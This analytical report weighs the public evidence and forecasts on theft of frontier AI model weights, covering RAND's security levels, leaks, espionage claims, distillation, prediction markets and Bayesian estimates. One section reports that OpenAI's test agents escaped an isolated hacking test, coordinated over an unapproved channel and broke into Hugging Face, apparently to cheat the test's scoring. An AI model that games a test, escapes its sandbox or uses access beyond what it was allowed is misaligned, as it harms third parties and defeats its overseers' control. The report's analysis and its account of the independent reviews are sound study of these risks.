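To model the theft of AI weights the way SaferAI modelled ransomware, an analyst would need to know how many attackers try, how often they succeed and what they take, but there is little public information on any of these. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have confirmed that an outsider broke in and copied the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer does not release the weights). The public evidence consists of two leaks, several thefts of other things, some judgements about how good the defences are, and claims that spies are already inside the companies.

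### RAND's security levels

Most judgements about the defences use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report concentrates on weights because stealing them saves a thief the cost of training. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, whereas someone who has a model's weights can run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

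RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each class. A developer at a given level could probably stop attackers of the matching class.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state hacking units |
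| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy newsletter, quotes RAND as saying that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

A security level describes what would happen if a certain kind of attacker tried to steal the weights, but not how often such attackers try, so a developer at SL3 might have its weights stolen this year or never.

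RAND also counted 38 routes by which an attacker might obtain weights. It included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against any digital system, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. It also included a few that several experts said states had used in secret, which readers can't check. The count therefore shows how much a developer has to defend, not how many people have tried to steal weights.

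Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, commented on the combined scores and met in workshops. The procedure was similar to a Delphi study but had no seed questions. RAND encouraged the experts to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the routes. If nobody objected to a score, the experts may have agreed with it or not looked at it.

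Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies and another four had done so earlier. They knew the defences better than outsiders could, but they also had interests that may have led them to overstate or understate the threat. A security chief can ask for a bigger budget if the threat looks serious, but his employer looks worse if its defences seem weak. RAND gains attention and donations when policymakers worry about the subject, and one of the authors worked at Pattern Labs, a security company.

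### Two leaks

RAND said that one of the most capable models of its time, and "arguably two", had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model that seemed to perform almost as well as GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model that an employee of an early customer had leaked.

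The evidence for both leaks is strong, because anyone could download the files and run them. Mensch's admission embarrassed his company, though he had a reason to call the model old. If it was old, it may not have been among the most capable models at the time, which could be why RAND wrote "arguably".

In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so the two leaks are a poor reference class for targeted theft from companies that keep their weights on their own guarded servers. The leaks also became known only because the leakers published the files. A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would want to keep them secret, so the public could easily never learn of the theft.

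### Documents, know-how and access

The most thoroughly tested evidence of theft from an AI developer comes from a case that did not involve model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the files were not trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. Prosecutors had an interest in winning, but the defence could challenge their evidence, and the jury had to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt.

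Ding took confidential documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. According to prosecutors, he copied them over about a year. This is good evidence that an insider could take sensitive material from a leading developer for a long time before anyone stopped him, but weaker evidence that he could have taken weights. RAND points out that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and that most employees who use a model don't need unrestricted read access to its weights.

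RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes weights from the techniques developers use to build better models. These techniques are much harder to guard because they are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of techniques could match a model with an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise need. Unlike someone who stole the weights, the rival would still have to train the model.

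*Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system, in which a hacker obtained private information about the company's technology. The newsletter also lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming application, Claude Code. This code is separate from the weights of the model that the application uses.

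In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access through a contractor's systems, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. This admission was against the company's interest, so it is good evidence that outsiders got in. But a person can use a model through a contractor's account without having a copy of its weights. Anthropic could end that use by cutting off the account, but a thief with the weights could keep running the model indefinitely.

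### Copying through outputs

Much of the public argument about stolen AI concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model may imitate some of the original's abilities, but the developer never has the original weights. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation.

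In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, Anthropic claimed that seven China-based developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had carried out distillation attacks since February, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic can see the questions that users send to its models, so it has first-hand evidence of unusual use, but it inferred who was behind the accounts. The accused companies compete with Anthropic, which would benefit from restrictions on them, and no court has tested its claims.

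In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Both were considering how to respond to Kimi K3, a strong new model from Moonshot AI. Transformer adds that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

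A reader who sees a headline about China stealing American AI should check what was allegedly taken. RAND's study adds to the confusion because its definition covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights.

Even if every accusation of distillation is true, the probability of weight theft barely changes. Distillation would show that rivals badly want the abilities of American models, which makes an attempted theft more likely. But a company that can get much of what it wants by querying a model has less reason to risk a break-in. Nobody has measured either effect.

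China's government regularly denies that it steals foreign technology or hacks foreign companies. It would probably deny this even if it did, so its denials are weak evidence.

### How strong are the defences?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people who knew about security assessments of the companies. If so, the companies could probably stop criminals but not a determined state. Outlets around the world soon repeated the report. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carried a version from Reuters, which said it could not verify the claim and that neither company had immediately replied. These articles all repeat one newspaper's reporting, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

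Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched security at both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also spoke on the record, and said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Rosen now directs research at a think tank on AI policy, as UDN's *Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* notes, and she wants the government to help the companies more. Her work becomes more important if people believe the defences are weak. However, because she gave her name, she could lose her reputation if she is wrong, a risk the two unnamed people don't face.

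*Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put the leading developers at roughly SL3 earlier in 2026. The three sources seem to agree, but they may all rely on the same assessment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Faisal writes for a small technology site, and the other articles report only a milder reply, in which Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights. If Faisal is right, the rating is an outsider's estimate and could be too high or too low, because RAND may have missed some of the defences or some of their weaknesses.

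The best evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, as Gupta and Faisal both report. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own security, but this admission may have done Anthropic little harm. Anthropic added that no leading developer met the required standard, which spreads the blame and supports its case for government help. It was also about to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to warn investors of risks.

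OpenAI does not seem to have made a similar admission, so the claim about its security level depends more on Rosen and the two unnamed people. In November, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it took protecting its technology seriously "as a matter of national importance", which could be true at any security level.

A single level can also leave out a developer's strong defences, because one weak spot can result in a low rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic already used at least one measure that RAND recommends for SL4.

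If the rating is right, a state that made a serious attempt to steal the weights would have a good chance of succeeding. To estimate the probability of a theft, an analyst also needs to know how likely a serious attempt is. The same week, the NSA warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. That makes the models more valuable to a foreign government, which is a reason to expect more attempts. Neither the rating nor the warning is evidence that a theft has happened.

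### Spies and unnamed insiders

One claim comes closer to describing an actual theft. In 2025 Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, published a report on the dangers to American data centres. While talking to national security officials and data-centre operators, they learned that someone had attacked a leading technology company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

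The brothers did not see the attack themselves, and the public version does not name the company or their source. "Intellectual property" could mean weights, chip designs, code or documents. Gladstone AI gains business if the government takes such dangers seriously. But its advisers talk to people with access to secret information, and they would damage those relationships by inventing a story. The claim is therefore some evidence that thieves have taken something valuable from an AI data centre, but only slight evidence that they took weights.

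A former OpenAI researcher also described to the brothers two flaws that could have allowed an attacker to steal weights. The researcher said that one of the flaws had been reported on the company's internal messaging system and that it remained open for months. OpenAI replied that it was not clear what the claims referred to, and that they "appear outdated". That reply disputes that the company is vulnerable now more than that it was vulnerable in the past. The researcher had first-hand knowledge, but the flaws don't prove that anyone stole weights.

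Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, added that criminal gangs had already stolen intellectual property from the chip company Nvidia, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than those gangs. This is a reasonable argument that Chinese intelligence could steal model weights, but it assumes that AI developers are no better protected than Nvidia was, and it doesn't show whether Chinese intelligence has tried.

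Jacob Coxon said he was "90% sure" that there were Chinese spies inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a claim about infiltration, not theft. He may have seen things there that outsiders have not, though a warning like his also attracts public attention. Even if he is right, a spy could work in a department with no access to the weights, could be waiting for orders, or could be after know-how instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered human spying a highly feasible way for attackers of every class to obtain know-how.

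There is better evidence that people have tried to get inside AI companies. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that people using false identities had targeted it by applying for jobs. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing and also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic would know about suspicious applicants first-hand, and investors could sue if it misled them. But companies also protect themselves from lawsuits by listing every danger they can think of, so we can't tell from the filing how many applicants there were. We also can't tell whether they worked for China, since people sometimes apply for jobs under false names to collect the salary.

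The following table compares the main claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | First-hand? | What the source gains | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two leading models leaked | RAND, from press reports | No, but anyone could test the files | Attention to its research | People trusted with a copy can leak it |
| Ding took Google's secrets | US prosecutors, and a jury agreed | The jury saw the evidence | A conviction | An insider can take documents |
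| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Yes | Little, since it is embarrassing | Unauthorised use of a model |
| Chinese companies distilled Claude | Anthropic | Yes for the use, no for who was behind it | Restrictions on its rivals | Copying through outputs |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Two unnamed people | Unknown | Unknown | Weak defences against states |
| Anthropic could not stop the most capable attackers | Anthropic | Yes | Legal protection and a case for government help | Weak defences at Anthropic |
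| Thieves took intellectual property from a data centre | Unnamed people, through Gladstone AI | No | Business for Gladstone AI | A theft, but not clearly of weights |
| Chinese spies are inside both companies | Coxon | Partly, as a former employee | Public attention | His belief in infiltration |
| Applicants used false identities | Anthropic | Yes | Legal protection | Attempts to get inside |

No entry is a first-hand report that someone broke in and copied weights. Only the data-centre claim might describe such a theft, and it is among the hardest to check. The entries shouldn't be added together, because most of them concern different events. Ten pieces of evidence that developers lose documents, suffer unauthorised use or have weak security don't amount to one confirmed theft of weights, though they do make it hard to argue that such a theft is impossible.

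### What outside reviewers added after the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders usually have to rely on a developer's own account of what happened inside its systems. A breach in July 2026 shows how much a fuller investigation can change such an account. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know who was behind it.

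OpenAI took responsibility five days later. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the company said in a blog post that its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' usual refusals for the test. According to the company, the models were looking for the test's solutions in order to cheat. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, it wrote that "all evidence" suggested they had pursued this narrow goal.

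This admission went against OpenAI's own interests, and its central claim held up. But OpenAI also chose what to emphasise, and an AI model that goes too far while cheating on a test sounds less alarming than one that attacks other companies for reasons nobody understands.

In late August METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own reviews. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also reached a different conclusion about the motive, which seemed to be mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

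The scale of the breach also became clearer. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and accessed hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. "Secrets" usually means passwords and access keys, so this doesn't show that the agents reached any weights. The outside reviewers may not deserve all the credit for the new information, since OpenAI had also had five more weeks to investigate and published a longer technical report on the same day. But knowing that outsiders would publish their own findings gave the company a strong reason to be thorough.

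OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Decoder had reported in July that OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity at about the same time as Hugging Face did. Both accounts can be true, because the team could have noticed the activity before it understood the cause. But if a developer needs a week to recognise an attack by its own agents, it may need much longer to notice a careful spy, so its silence may be weak evidence that no theft has occurred.

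METR's review is stronger evidence than the SL3 rating because METR could examine what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. Anthropic objects that RAND had no such access when it made the rating, if Faisal reports the objection correctly. The company could fix that by giving reviewers access. On the day the *Financial Times* published its report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, though he was talking about the models' abilities and safety measures. Reviewers with access would not be completely independent, since they would need the developers' permission to keep working, but they could still publish facts that a company would rather leave out, as METR did.

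### No public count of attempts

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has written to AI developers asking for data on known attempts to steal their models. No answers seem to have become public by early December 2026. The companies may have replied privately, still be preparing their answers or have decided not to reply, so outsiders can infer very little from the lack of public answers about how many attempts there have been.

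American law doesn't seem to impose a general duty to tell the public when someone steals model weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a theft of weights to a state office if it results in death or injury. The office doesn't publish the individual reports, and the requirement wouldn't cover a theft by a spy who quietly studies the model. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to publicly disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and it should now apply to Anthropic. But the company decides whether an incident is material, and the government can delay disclosure to protect national security. Both rules also depend on the developer noticing the theft.

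Developers share some information about threats with each other and with the government. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, calls for stronger channels between companies and public agencies. Such channels may help defenders respond to an attack, but without a published count, outsiders can't tell whether developers face two serious attempts a year or two hundred.

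Counting attempts would also require an agreed definition. A company that counted every deceptive email to its staff might report thousands, while one that counted only intruders who reached the servers holding the weights might report none. The more careful company could then look like the more frequent victim. An independent body could collect reports under one definition and publish only the total, without naming the companies. It could also record how each attempt was discovered. If most were discovered through outside tips rather than the developers' own monitoring, that would suggest the developers were missing others.

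## What probabilities have been given for weight theft, and do they hold up?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often thieves try to steal model weights, but several groups have estimated the chance that someone will succeed. Their figures run from 7% to 78%, though the highest is not a probability. Much of the spread arises because the questions concern different events.

### Polls and markets

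The 78% comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a detailed story about how AI might develop over a few years. On 16 November 2024, participants in an AI security workshop in Berkeley, California, said whether they agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company before 2030". Of the 27 who answered, 21 (78%) agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

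Someone who thinks a theft is 55% likely and someone who is certain of it would both agree with that statement. If agreeing means a probability above 50%, disagreeing means one below 50%, and neutral means 50%, the group's average could be anywhere from 46% to 89%. Readers often mistake a share of respondents for a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that the institute had reported probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress without asking its panel for any. The institute then changed its wording.

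The workshop's participants answered anonymously, so nobody can check their individual interests. They had chosen to attend an event about AI security, which people who think the weights are safe have little reason to do. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the venue, has published a talk, *Security*, in which a specialist says that leading developers are not protected against a state that makes them a priority. The participants may well be right, since they know more about the defences than most people, but many of them would gain work or funding if others agreed with them.

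The story goes further than the poll, with China stealing the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Dean gives no probability for this theft, but readers can already check one assumption behind it. In December 2024 he put OpenAI and Anthropic at the second of RAND's five security levels, and he expected the leading American company to reach about the third by December 2026. The newspaper report that Daily Sabah carried that month puts both companies at or just below the third. If the report is correct, Dean predicted the defences fairly well, but that doesn't show whether or when China will attempt a theft.

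A scenario writer also has to choose what happens next, even when the odds are close to even. In January 2025, ten people at a second session estimated a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 weight theft within a month. In Dean's scenario it does, and he explains that he adjusted the figure upward because the officials he describes pay closer attention to AI. That is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but readers shouldn't treat each event as a forecast.

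Forecasting websites give probabilities, but from few people. In December 2024, Metaculus, where volunteers forecast for points and reputation, showed a median of 65% from six forecasters for *Will the model weights of any AI system…*. The question is whether weights from a frontier developer will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. An employee posting an old, weak model online would presumably count, though that is much less serious than a state copying the best one. With so few forecasters, the median could also shift a long way if two of them changed their minds.

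One older Metaculus forecast can be checked against the outcome. In May 2022 the site asked whether the weights of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023. The median forecast from 57 people was 1%, and no leak happened. About two months after the deadline, someone leaked Meta's next large language model, LLaMA. The forecasters may have been right about one model over eight months, but anyone who applied their 1% to Meta's models in general would soon have been surprised.

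On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price of a contract serves as the probability. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce…* had 36 traders and a price of 41%. It pays out only if, before 2027, Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. By early December, none of the four appeared to have done so.

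Two automated traders had estimated probabilities below 41%, one at 18% and the other at about 25%, because an announcement requires a successful theft, a theft of weights rather than code or documents, and a company willing to admit it. The first then bet 78 units of play money, which moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. Because one small bet could move the price that much, the price is weak evidence of what a crowd believes.

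The other automated trader cited the AI 2027 story as one reason for its bet, because the story places China's theft in 2027, not 2026. The story itself drew on a poll, so the published figures are not independent, and averaging them would count some opinions twice.

Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed…* stood at 50% in December 2025, with three traders. New markets on the site often start at 50%, so this may be little more than the starting value. The latest of these forecasts is about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Metaculus's *Will it be confirmed before 2027…* asks whether it will be confirmed that the agents "exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights", meaning copied them out of the company's systems. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%.

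| Event | Source and date | People | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals weights from a US company before 2030 | Dean's poll, November 2024 | 27 | 78% agree that it is most likely |
| Weights from a frontier developer are stolen or leaked before 2030 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 6 | 65% |
| A public source names a Russian actor as the thief before 2030 | Manifold, December 2025 | 3 | 50% |
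| One of four developers announces a theft before 2027 | Manifold, May 2026 | 36 | 41% |
| Someone confirms before 2027 that the Hugging Face agents took OpenAI's weights | Metaculus, September 2026 | 14 | 7% |

Some traders may have inside information. According to *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement*, AI researchers gave away news of a public statement about AI risk on Manifold more than a week before its release. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. An employee who knew of a theft could make a market on it more accurate by betting, but outsiders couldn't tell that bet from a guess.

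### Theft, detection, disclosure and attribution

The forecasts in the table concern different events in a sequence. A thief copies the weights, the developer or a government notices, somebody tells the public, and somebody names the thief. Suppose the probability of theft is 25%, someone notices half of all thefts, the public hears about 80% of those, and a government names the thief in half of the public cases. The probability is then 12.5% for detection, 10% for disclosure and 5% for attribution. All four figures describe the same danger, but quoting the probability of attribution makes it look a fifth as large as quoting the probability of theft.

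A reader can also work backwards from a forecast of disclosure:

probability of theft = probability of public confirmation / share of thefts that become public

In the example, the public hears about 40% of thefts (half are noticed, and 80% of those are disclosed). A 10% chance of public confirmation would therefore imply a 25% chance of theft (10% / 0.4). If only 20% of thefts became public, the same forecast would imply a 50% chance of theft, and if 80% did, 12.5%.

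Dividing in this way is less accurate over long periods, because several thefts may occur and only one has to become public. If thieves steal weights three times before 2030 and each theft has a 40% chance of becoming public, there is a 78% chance that at least one does. Delay causes the opposite error. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but the public learned of it only in 2024, so a forecast ending in 2023 would not have counted it.

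A state that stole weights would have good reasons to keep quiet. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that exposure would damage the state's diplomatic relations and lead developers to tighten their security, perhaps preventing a second theft. It adds that releasing the model or selling access to it would help the developer recognise it. The share of state thefts that become public may therefore be well below 40%, whereas it is close to 100% for leaks by people who want attention.

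By the same formula, if 40% of thefts become public, Manifold's 41% chance of an announcement implies a 103% chance of theft, which is impossible. Anyone who believed the price had to think that developers would detect and announce more than 40% of thefts, or that several thefts would happen within eight months. More plausibly, the price was too high.

The two forecasts of events before 2030 are also hard to reconcile. If there is a 65% chance of any theft or leak and a 50% chance that a public source will name a Russian thief, only 15 percentage points remain for every other possibility, including thefts by China, leaks by employees and thefts that nobody notices. Different people made the forecasts in different years, so nobody has contradicted himself, but a reader can't accept both.

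For the Hugging Face agents, the 7% forecast implies a 10% chance that they took weights, if a theft had a 70% chance of being confirmed. Assuming a 40% chance of confirmation gives about 18%, which is probably too high because OpenAI and outside reviewers had already examined what the agents did and were more likely than usual to discover any copying. Dean had estimated that an attempt by the leading company's best model to copy itself out of its servers would succeed less than 1% of the time at the end of 2026. But the Metaculus question covers any OpenAI weights, and it came after agents had escaped from a test.

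### An illustrative estimate

An analyst who distrusts all these forecasts can try to build an estimate from the record. The illustrative calculation below uses assumed inputs to show how much each one affects the result.

Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about attempted thefts. If five such developers had gone three years without a confirmed theft, or 15 developer-years in total, and 40% of thefts become public, what would be the chance that at least one of the five suffers a theft in the next year?

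The analyst first estimates the chance of a confirmed theft at one developer in one year. None in 15 developer-years doesn't mean that the chance is zero, so she needs a prior. A common choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. It works as if she had already seen *a* thefts and *b* years without one. After the real record, her estimate is:

(*a* + confirmed thefts) / (*a* + *b* + developer-years)

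The uniform prior (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) treats every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally believable. The Jeffreys prior (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5), which statisticians often use when they know little, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%. A Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior suits someone who expects about one confirmed theft in ten developer-years but thinks the true rate is probably much lower.

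She then divides the result by 0.4 to include thefts that the public never hears about. Finally, she calculates the chance that all five developers avoid theft and subtracts it from one. With the uniform prior, each developer has an 85.3% chance of avoiding theft, so the chance that all five do is 0.853^5, or 45%. That leaves a 55% chance of at least one theft.

| Step | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
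|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft at one developer in a year | 1/17 = 5.9% | 0.5/16 = 3.1% | 0.1/16 = 0.6% |
| Any theft at one developer (divide by 0.4) | 14.7% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| All five escape | 45% | 67% | 92% |
| At least one theft among the five | 55% | 33% | 8% |

This method applies the prior to confirmed thefts instead of all thefts, and it uses one average rate for each developer although the rate is uncertain. Applying each prior to the rate of all thefts and averaging over every possible value of that rate gives 45%, 28% and 6%. These simplifications therefore matter much less than the choice of prior.

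The three analysts' estimates differ by a factor of seven, even though all three have seen the same record. With no confirmed thefts, the numerator in the formula is *a*, the number of thefts the analyst assumed before seeing the record. More years without a theft would lower all three estimates but would not bring them closer in relative terms. After 100 developer-years with no confirmed theft, the uniform prior would still give an annual rate ten times as high as the Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior does.

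A uniform prior is a strong assumption about theft, even if it sounds neutral. Before any evidence, it implies an 83% chance that at least one of the five developers will have a confirmed theft in a single year. Hardly anyone who follows the industry would have given that estimate three years ago, which is a good reason to distrust the 55%. The 8% isn't necessarily right either, because the expectation of one theft in ten developer-years is also a guess.

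Changing the other assumptions gives the following results:

| Assumption | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 55% | 33% | 8% |
| 80% of thefts become public | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| 20% of thefts become public | 82% | 57% | 15% |
| Thefts are twice as frequent next year | 82% | 57% | 15% |
| One past leak counts as a confirmed theft | 82% | 74% | 61% |

Counting just one of the leaks that RAND cites raises optimistic estimates the most. The lowest estimate rises from 8% to 61%, because one real theft counts for more than the tenth of a theft that the prior assumed.

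An analyst has to decide which event she is estimating before she counts leaks, and there are good reasons not to count either of these. Meta's LLaMA leaked before the three years began, and Mistral is not one of the five developers. Both leaks came from copies that the developers had given to outsiders. Dividing by 0.4 is also wrong for files that someone posts publicly online. Without that division, one leak in 15 developer-years gives a 30% to 47% chance of another next year, depending on the prior.

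The record is also of little help in predicting next year if attackers are improving. Meserole (2026), in testimony for the Frontier Model Forum, said that AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding unknown weaknesses in software. He described this as continuing a long trend. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and they were about right. But nobody knows how many more thefts a given rise in test scores would cause.

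Defenders have the same tools. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Of the 42 who chose to answer a section on cybersecurity, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, but 81% thought AI was very likely to improve every kind of defence they were asked about. Doubling the number of thefts is therefore only one of several plausible assumptions.

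Thieves may also have less to gain than before. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights add little if freely available models are only a couple of months behind the best ones. He makes an exception for unreleased models, which may be the ones a state wants most.

The estimate therefore depends mainly on the prior, on whether leaks count, and on the share of thefts that become public. Researchers could partly measure that share by studying how often companies detect thefts and how often they disclose them. To measure detection, developers can hire a team to try to copy a harmless dummy file from their servers. If monitoring detects 12 of 20 successful copies, the detection rate is around 60% for attackers of that skill, though a state's best hackers would be harder to catch. To estimate disclosure, a regulator or insurer could compare the thefts companies reported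 to it confidentially with those they made public.

A better reference class could partly replace the prior. Chip designers and defence contractors also hold files that states want, and court records and official investigations show how often some of them had such files stolen. Those records leave out thefts that nobody noticed. A state's intentions are harder to measure, because it may ignore a developer for years and then make one determined attempt.

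### Should anyone publish such numbers?

Dean publishes his estimates and raw poll results and invites readers to disagree with them. The main argument for publishing a number with its inputs is that critics then have something specific to dispute. If an analyst publishes 55% and a uniform prior, critics can show that the analyst assumed a full theft before looking at the record, which they couldn't do if the analyst had said only that theft is "a serious possibility."

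Probability estimates can also guide spending when people disagree about them. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of damage and a security programme would halve the chance of one next year. The programme is worth $400 million to an analyst who puts that chance at 8% and $2.75 billion to one who puts it at 55%. If it costs $300 million, both should support it without needing to settle their disagreement, but if it costs $1 billion, they need to find out who is right.

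Estimates that depend on stated conditions are even more useful. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with and without certain protections. They predicted that AI would add little to the risk if developers kept model weights closed and prevented users from bypassing safeguards, and if companies that make synthetic genetic material screened their orders. Keeping weights closed only helps if nobody steals them, so the value of that protection depends partly on the probability of theft.

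The first argument against publishing estimates is that they can be falsely precise, a concern raised by participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling. A figure of 46.9% from ten people is an example. Some experts would rather give no number. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much risk of an AI-caused catastrophe society should accept, 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a threshold.

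Estimates also change meaning as people repeat them. In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But when the Institute for Security and Technology announced the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), it reported that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. These are different findings, because half the respondents could give a probability of 33% or more without any of them expecting the event. The institute ran the survey itself, so journalists working quickly are unlikely to report such results more accurately.

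Advocates can choose whichever figure suits them. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* wants stronger security and calls the problem "quite solvable". The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* supports its case with a 150% rise in China-related hacking in 2024, as counted by CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers. Someone arguing for stronger security could quote 78% for theft by a state, while a company that opposes new rules could quote 7%. Both would be quoting accurately, but the figures concern different events, and few listeners would notice.

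Keeping the estimates private wouldn't prevent this, because advocates can make their case without numbers. According to Alper, Khanna wrote that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity, without giving a probability. Officials who fund security also have to act on some estimate, even if they never write it down. A better answer to the objections is to publish each figure with its exact wording, its date, the number of people behind it and the range of their answers. The worst misreadings of the existing forecasts come from leaving out these details.

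### What a better study would contain

None of the published forecasts came from a panel whose accuracy anyone had tested. A better study would start with seed questions about past breaches whose details official investigators or courts have established. In 2023, for example, Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's email service and read American officials' messages. Experts could give a range for how long the intrusion lasted and say whether Microsoft or a customer noticed it first (it was a customer, the State Department). Ten or more such questions, about cases obscure enough that few experts remember the answers, would show whose ranges are too narrow.

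These questions can come only from breaches that somebody discovered, so an expert could do well on all of them and still be badly wrong about how many thefts remain hidden.

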